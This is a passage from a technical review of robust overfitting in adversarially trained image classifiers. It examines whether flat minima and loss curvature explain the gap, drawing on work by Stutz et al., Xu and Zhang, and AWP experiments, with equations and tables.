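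The distillation results support the hard-image explanation, but they also fit the shared-feature explanation of Wei and colleagues, who found that soft labels preserve shared features up to the last checkpoint. A teacher that is unsure about hard images probably also gives some probability to similar classes. To separate the two explanations, one could train some students on real images with soft labels only for the unlearnable images, and others with soft labels only for the rest. If hard images are the cause, only the first group should avoid the late fall in robust accuracy.

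Network size poses a problem for the hard-image explanation. WideResNet-28-10 has only a third as many unlearnable images as ResNet-18, yet its robust accuracy fell by about as much, 8.2 points in a run by Rice and colleagues compared with 8.4 points for a PreAct ResNet-18 in a run by Wu and colleagues. Lee and Chung's theory allows for this, since a handful of unlearnable examples is enough to ruin robustness in their model. But if a handful is enough, the theory doesn't explain why the damage in their CIFAR-10 experiment grew with the share of such images.

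## Whether flat minima explain the gap

Curvature penalties rest on the assumption that a network is more robust on new images if small changes to its weights barely raise its adversarial loss. The usual argument is that training and test images give loss surfaces of similar shape, with minima in slightly different places. This small shift raises the loss much less if the trained weights lie in a wide valley than if they lie in a narrow one.

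Flatter networks tend to have a smaller robust generalisation gap. They also tend to fit the attacked training images less closely, which narrows the gap by itself, so it is hard to tell how much flatness contributes.

### Flatness and the scale of the weights

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues objected that some measures of flatness depend on the scale of the weights, which can change without affecting any prediction. Many convolutional networks normalise the outputs of their layers, so doubling all the convolutional weights leaves every prediction the same. A weight change of a given size is then half as large relative to the weights, and the curvature falls to a quarter. The eigenvalues of the rescaled network described earlier followed this rule closely while its robustness stayed the same, so raw curvature alone cannot determine robustness.

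Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, reply that the objection does not apply if weight changes are measured relative to the weights. For their main measure, they add random noise to each layer, up to half the length of that layer's weight vector, and average the rise in adversarial loss over ten draws. Doubling a layer's weights also doubles the permitted noise, so the result stays the same. They rerun the image attack on every noisy network because reusing old perturbations would underestimate the loss.

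A second measure uses the most harmful weight change that stays within 0.075% of each layer's weight norm. AWP trains against similar worst-case changes.

### Flat networks fit the training images less closely

Stutz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with AT and many of its variants. Across all their networks, the average rise in loss under weight noise had a correlation of 0.85 with adversarial loss on test images. The worst-case measure had a correlation of only 0.54.

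The first figure, though impressive, concerns loss rather than accuracy. Late in training, adversarial test loss reached about 4, well above the 2.30 that results from assigning equal probability to all ten classes, because the networks were confidently wrong on many attacked images. Lowering the loss from 4 to 3 mostly makes the wrong answers less confident.

Across the 19 methods whose error rates Stutz and colleagues tabulate, the average rise in loss has a correlation of 0.66 with robust test error, 0.86 with the gap between training and test error, and −0.86 with robust training error. Flatter networks therefore tend to make more errors on the training images. After a linear adjustment for training error, the correlation between the rise in loss and test error drops to about 0.05.

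That adjustment could hide a real benefit if flatness works precisely by preventing too close a fit. It also relies on only 19 networks, tested on 1,000 images each, so every test error has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Still, the same problem is visible without any statistics in the five networks with the highest robust training errors:

| Addition to AT | Robust training error | Rise in loss under weight noise | Robust test error |
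|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled images | 43.2% | 0.32 | 48.9% |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen image changes) | 47.9% | 0.49 | 54.0% |
| AWP | 43.1% | 0.35 | 54.3% |
| Self-supervision (an extra task without labels) | 45.0% | 0.33 | 57.1% |
| Entropy-SGD (an optimiser that favours wide minima) | 46.1% | 0.28 | 58.6% |

Entropy-SGD gives the flattest of the five networks but the highest test error, while AutoAugment gives the least flat network and the second-lowest test error. AWP and unlabelled images give almost the same training error and flatness, but their test errors differ by 5.4 points.

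Flatness is more closely related to how much robustness a network loses late in training. In the AT run, flatness began to worsen at about epoch 60 of 150, when adversarial test loss started to rise. Stutz and colleagues also split their methods into three groups by final test error. The worst group's average error was 61.0% and the best group's was 54.3%, and loss under weight noise rose three times as much in the worst group (1.21 against 0.40). With early stopping, the two groups' errors were 54.4% and 53.6%, so the methods that ended up sharp had been nearly as robust as the best group earlier in training.

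### The weight-curvature index

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, derived a measure from the PAC-Bayesian bound that rescaling cannot change. They give the prior and the posterior the same noise variance $\sigma_k^2$ in layer $k$. Let $W_k$ be the layer's weight matrix and $H_k$ the Hessian for those weights. The layer then adds at most

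$$\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{2\beta\sigma_k^2}+\sigma_k^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)$$

to the bound. The first term comes from the divergence, and the second limits the rise in training loss. At the best variance, their sum is $\sqrt{2/\beta}$ times the square root of $\|W_k\|_F^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)$. Adding up the layers and dropping the constant gives the index:

$$\mathrm{WCI}=\sum_k\sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)}.$$

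If a layer's weights double and the network's predictions stay the same, the first factor grows fourfold and the second falls to a quarter of its value. The index is undefined if a layer's trace is negative. The derivation also omits the difference between the trained network's test loss and the average test loss of its noisy copies. Xu and Zhang justify this omission by citing evidence that the difference shrinks as the rise in training loss gets smaller.

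In AT runs of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the index followed the robust generalisation gap, including its growth during robust overfitting. The weight norms had the most influence on the index early in training, and the Hessian trace had the most after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. The index also fluctuated strongly, and Xu and Zhang say they do not understand why.

They then trained with an algorithm that, after epoch 100, adjusted the learning rate whenever the index exceeded a threshold. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 53.80% and ended at 52.98%, compared with 53.04% and 46.35% for the usual schedule. A cyclic schedule, which needs no curvature measurement, ended at 50.85%.

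This result is weaker evidence for the role of curvature than it seems. Thresholds from 10 to 100 all worked about equally well, so the exact value of the index may not have mattered much. If the algorithm mainly lowered the learning rate when the index was high, as the theory behind it suggests, it slowed late training and acted much like early stopping. A control run that used the same learning rates without measuring the index would show whether the measurement added anything beyond the schedule.

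### Training noise as a posterior

The July 2026 version of the paper, *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, replaces the index with an analysis of how curvature and noise change during training. If the same network were trained many times on the same images, with only the random batches changed, the weights at any epoch would differ somewhat between runs. Xu and Zhang treat the distribution of those weights as the posterior $Q$ and approximate it by a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$.

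Two terms of the linear bound then depend strongly on this spread:

$$\frac12\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\ln\det\Sigma.$$

Two terms in the PAC-Bayesian bound depend on how widely the posterior spreads the weights. The first is the extra training loss caused by randomly perturbing the weights around their mean. The second comes from the divergence between the posterior and the prior, and grows as the posterior contracts. The trace objective of Wang and colleagues includes the first term for the special case in which every weight has variance $\sigma_0^2$. Xu and Zhang estimate both terms at successive epochs to see which changes accompany robust overfitting.

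### How the learning rate limits curvature

Gradient descent cannot converge to a minimum where the loss curves too sharply for its learning rate. For a single weight, with loss curvature $h$, learning rate $\eta$ and no momentum, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $h=30$, this factor is −2, so each step overshoots the minimum and doubles the distance.

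Momentum adds a fraction $\kappa$ of the previous update to the current one. The weights then remain stable only if

$$h<\frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\eta}.$$

Xu and Zhang use $\kappa=0.9$ and the schedule of Rice and colleagues, which gives these limits:

| Epochs | Learning rate | Largest stable curvature |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0.1 | 38 |
| Next 50 | 0.01 | 380 |
| Last 50 | 0.001 | 3,800 |

After each drop, the network can therefore settle in places with ten times the curvature that was possible before. The limit only permits higher curvature, so Xu and Zhang need a separate argument for why AT would move towards it.

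Xu and Zhang's argument treats the loss as linear in small image perturbations, so the adversarial loss is the clean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the size of its gradient with respect to the image. When this loss is differentiated twice with respect to the weights, the Hessian gains a non-negative term that grows with $\varepsilon$. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, however, that term is nonzero only when some entry of the image gradient is exactly zero, which almost never happens. The proof therefore gives little reason to expect high curvature under the attacks used in the experiments. The measurements are better evidence, since the largest Hessian eigenvalues were higher in adversarial training than in ordinary training and increased as $\varepsilon$ was raised from 2/255 to 12/255.

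### What changes after the first drop

With a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalues rose about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150 and the gradient noise about doubled, while test robustness declined. Xu and Zhang conclude that the lower learning rate first contracts the posterior and improves test robustness, but that growing curvature and noise then increase $\frac12\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)$ and reduce robustness.

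Their own formula gives curvature a surprisingly small role in this increase. Let $h_i$ be the curvature in direction $i$, and $c_i$ the variance of the gradient noise in that direction. Once training has settled, the variance of the weights there is

$$\sigma_i^2=\frac{\eta\,c_i}{(1-\kappa)\,h_i\left(2-\frac{\eta h_i}{1+\kappa}\right)}.$$

Sharper directions have less variance, so most of the curvature cancels in the product that enters the bound:

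$$\frac12h_i\sigma_i^2=\frac{\eta\,c_i}{2(1-\kappa)\left(2-\frac{\eta h_i}{1+\kappa}\right)}.$$

Suppose a direction has curvature 19 at epoch 100, half the stability limit. Its curvature then rises fourfold and its gradient noise twofold by epoch 150. In units of the initial noise, the formula gives:

| Point in training | Learning rate | Curvature | Noise | $\frac12h_i\sigma_i^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
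| Before the first drop | 0.1 | 19 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Settled after it | 0.01 | 19 | 1 | 0.026 |
| Before the second drop | 0.01 | 76 | 2 | 0.063 |
| Settled after it | 0.001 | 76 | 2 | 0.005 |

Between the drops, the term grows by a factor of 2.4. The noise doubles, which alone would double the term, while curvature increases fourfold, which alone would raise it by only 19%. Curvature would have a much larger effect near the stability limit, but that limit had just risen tenfold.

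The last row raises another difficulty. In the run by Rice and colleagues, robust test error was far higher at the end of training than just after the first drop in the learning rate, though according to this term the second drop should have helped again.

The log-determinant term increases when the posterior contracts. Xu and Zhang say that after the first drop this increase cannot offset the fall in the variance term, but the comparison depends on how many directions one counts. They set $\beta=\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx224$, so a tenfold contraction adds 0.005 to the bound per direction. The total is 0.1 for the 20 directions they measure, but the network has about 11 million weights. For 1,000 directions the total would be 5.1, more than twice the cross-entropy of random guessing.

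### AWP, batch size and extra data

AWP allows a test by intervention because it acts on the weights during training. Xu and Zhang found that it kept the 20th-largest eigenvalue roughly constant. They also found that robust training loss fell less under AWP than under AT, which is a sign of underfitting. They evaluated AWP with 20 PGD steps and AT with ten, which may account for a little of the difference. Better test robustness under AWP could therefore come from lower curvature, a looser fit to the training images, or both. Xu and Zhang name a closer training fit without overfitting as a goal for future work on AWP.

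The batch-size experiments separate curvature from overfitting more clearly. Xu and Zhang trained with batches of 64, 128 and 256 images. Curvature changed similarly over training in all three runs, but the larger batches had much less gradient noise and a stronger decline in test robustness late in training. Curvature therefore cannot explain why the decline was stronger with larger batches.

These results also conflict with the account based on $\frac12\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)$, because less gradient noise should make that term smaller and the overfitting milder. Xu and Zhang explain the results with the log-determinant term, arguing that the posterior contracts too far when there is too little noise. Their theory can therefore account for worse overfitting whether the posterior widens or narrows, so it is hard to refute without measuring both terms over all the weights.

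RST, which adds unlabelled images, generally lowered test loss and error but did not suppress curvature as consistently as AWP did. Across datasets, curvature and robust overfitting did vary together, as the curvature explanation predicts. Both were greater on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and smaller on SVHN. But these datasets also differ in how hard their images are to classify, which could affect curvature and overfitting independently.

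### What the measurements leave open

Xu and Zhang measure curvature and gradient noise only in the 20 directions with the largest eigenvalues. They argue that changes over time in these directions represent changes across all directions if the variances in the other directions stay nearly constant. But in their formula, every variance is proportional to the learning rate, apart from a smaller correction. When the learning rate drops tenfold, the variance therefore also falls about tenfold in every direction where it settles at its new level, which violates their condition.

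Xu and Zhang also infer the covariance $\Sigma$ from the formula instead of measuring it across repeated runs. The formula assumes that the Hessian and the gradient-noise covariance commute, meaning that one set of directions diagonalises both. Tests within the 20 measured directions supported this assumption for AT and AWP, but less well for the late stages of ordinary training. The formula also requires positive curvature, so they leave out directions where it is negative.

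One could check the inferred covariance by starting many runs from the same checkpoint, varying only the random batches, and comparing the spread of the resulting weights with the formula. This would be simple but take a lot of compute. Estimating curvature and noise already took about 155 of the roughly 220 GPU-hours used for the paper.

The fourfold increase is in raw eigenvalues, which also depend on the scale of the weights. At these settings, weight decay could shrink the weights by about 60% over 50 epochs if the gradients did not enlarge them again. Halving the weights would raise the eigenvalues fourfold, but it would also raise the gradient-noise variance fourfold, and the variance only doubled. The scale-free measures of Xu and Zhang (2024) and Stutz and colleagues also worsen during robust overfitting. Rescaling is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase.

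The main evidence is a correlation over time within training runs. Training loss, curvature, gradient noise and test robustness all change together after the first drop, so their timing cannot show which change causes which.

### Broader tests and counterexamples

*Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) examined on a large scale whether measures of margin, smoothness and flatness remain related to robust generalisation when training conditions vary. According to Xu and Zhang (2024), it showed that no single measure estimates robust generalisation perfectly. They also cite later work in which flatness correlated poorly with robust generalisation and sharper minima sometimes had smaller gaps. These findings are compatible with those of Stutz and colleagues, whose highest correlation came from networks that had mostly trained to the end, because a measure can identify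 overfitted networks and still rank early-stopped ones badly.

Similar problems occur without attacks. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) tested whether 24 measures increase with generalisation error across many training conditions. They concluded that "No measure is robust" and found that average correlations could hide the failures. *Position* (2025) adds that a measure should stay the same under changes that don't affect a network's behaviour, such as rescaling the weights, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether the measure reflects a real cause.

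In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (ICLR 2026), Walter and colleagues instead ask whether a flat loss makes a network robust to attacks in the first place. According to Xu and Zhang, the conclusion of an earlier version was that flatness alone cannot fully explain adversarial robustness.

There is a reason to expect some connection. For a first layer with weight matrix $W$, changing an image $x$ by $\delta$ has the same effect as changing the weights:

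$$W(x+\delta)=\left(W+\frac{W\delta x^\top}{\|x\|_2^2}\right)x.$$

The relative change in the weights is at most $\|\delta\|_2/\|x\|_2$. If the loss on a particular image stays low under every weight change up to this size, it also stays low under the attack on that image.

But flatness measures apply the same weight change to many images and average over them, whereas an attacker chooses a different $\delta$ for each image. An attack can also be equivalent to a much larger weight change, as large as 6% for an image of length 30 and an attack of length 1.74. This is 77 times the limit in the worst-case measure of Stutz and colleagues.

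The loss can also be flat when the network is wrong, because the last-layer trace for AT does not depend on the correct label. Suppose an attack makes a network assign 99% probability to one wrong class and split the remaining 1% equally among the other nine classes. With a squared feature norm of 50, the trace is only about 1, compared with 23 in the earlier three-class example, but the cross-entropy is 6.8.

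This example does not refute the case for penalising curvature during adversarial training. Training also minimises a loss that rises when the network misclassifies attacked training images, so a flat but wrong solution does poorly on the combined objective. That loss does not include new images, so it cannot correct the network's errors on them.

### A marker and perhaps a partial cause

The evidence suggests that curvature is a marker of robust overfitting and possibly a partial cause of the gap, but it does not show that flatness alone explains the gap. Raw curvature can change fourfold while robustness stays the same, and scale-free flatness leaves large differences between networks unexplained. Changing the batch size also affected overfitting but had little effect on curvature.

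Some of AWP's benefit seems to come from something other than fitting the training images less closely. In Luo and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, AWP was more robust than MART on test images even though both fitted the attacked training images about equally well. However, those runs had no plain AT baseline, and AWP penalises steep slopes as well as curvature.

A more decisive experiment would train networks with and without a curvature penalty to the same adversarial training loss, then compare their scale-free flatness and test robustness. If the flatter networks were consistently more robust across several runs, it would be much more plausible that curvature affects robustness. If the difference in robustness disappeared, the penalty's benefit would come mainly from preventing the network from fitting the attacked training images too closely.
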